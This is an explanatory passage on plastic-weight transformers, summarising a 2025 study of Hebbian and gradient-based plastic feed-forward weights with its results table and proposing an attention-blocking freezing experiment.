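Ordinary language models hold their weights constant while answering, so a freezing test has to take place during training. A plastic transformer avoids this, because a researcher can freeze a connection while the model reads a single sequence. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, added plastic weights to the feed-forward layers of small transformers. In the notation used for earlier networks, the effective weight is W_ij + P_ij(t), and the Hebbian version follows

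P_ij(t+1) = (1 − η(t)) P_ij(t) + η(t) α_ij x_i(t) x_j(t)

The model computes the gate η(t) at each step, which controls how much new information enters and how fast old information fades. The coefficient α_ij sets how strongly each connection learns. A second version replaces the product x_i x_j with the self-generated gradient of Duan and colleagues.

Setting α_ij to zero before the sequence freezes the connection at W_ij. Setting it to zero later lets P_ij fade, as in the earlier Hebbian rule, but here the speed depends on the gate. In a copying task with 31 steps per sequence, the gate averaged about 0.084 in the gradient version and 0.0004 in the Hebbian one. At those averages, a connection in the gradient version would lose about 93% of its plastic weight over another 31 steps, almost resetting it. A connection in the Hebbian version would lose only about 1%, so it would be almost frozen.

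Chaudhary compared each plastic model with one trained without plasticity, using three seeds for each.

| Task and measure | Gradient plasticity | Hebbian plasticity | No plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, share recalled | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.721 |
| Linking cues to rewards, loss (lower is better) | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Classifying photographs from one example, accuracy | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.289 |
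| Classifying characters from one example, accuracy | 0.201 | 0.237 | 0.192 |

These differences are between separately trained models, so they don't show how much any one trained model relies on its plasticity. The gains are also small. Guessing among five classes gives 0.2, and the best score on characters was 0.237, far below that of Miconi and colleagues' network on a similar task. Chaudhary trained each model on at most a few hundred sequences. A freezing test would need a model that learns much more within a sequence, since otherwise the freeze would have little learning to prevent.

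A transformer can also attend directly to earlier examples, so it might answer correctly even with every plastic weight frozen. To test what the plastic weights store, a researcher could let the model read the examples, then block its attention to them before asking the question. The answer would then have to come through the plastic weights, and freezing them one at a time on the same sequences would show which ones the answer depends on.
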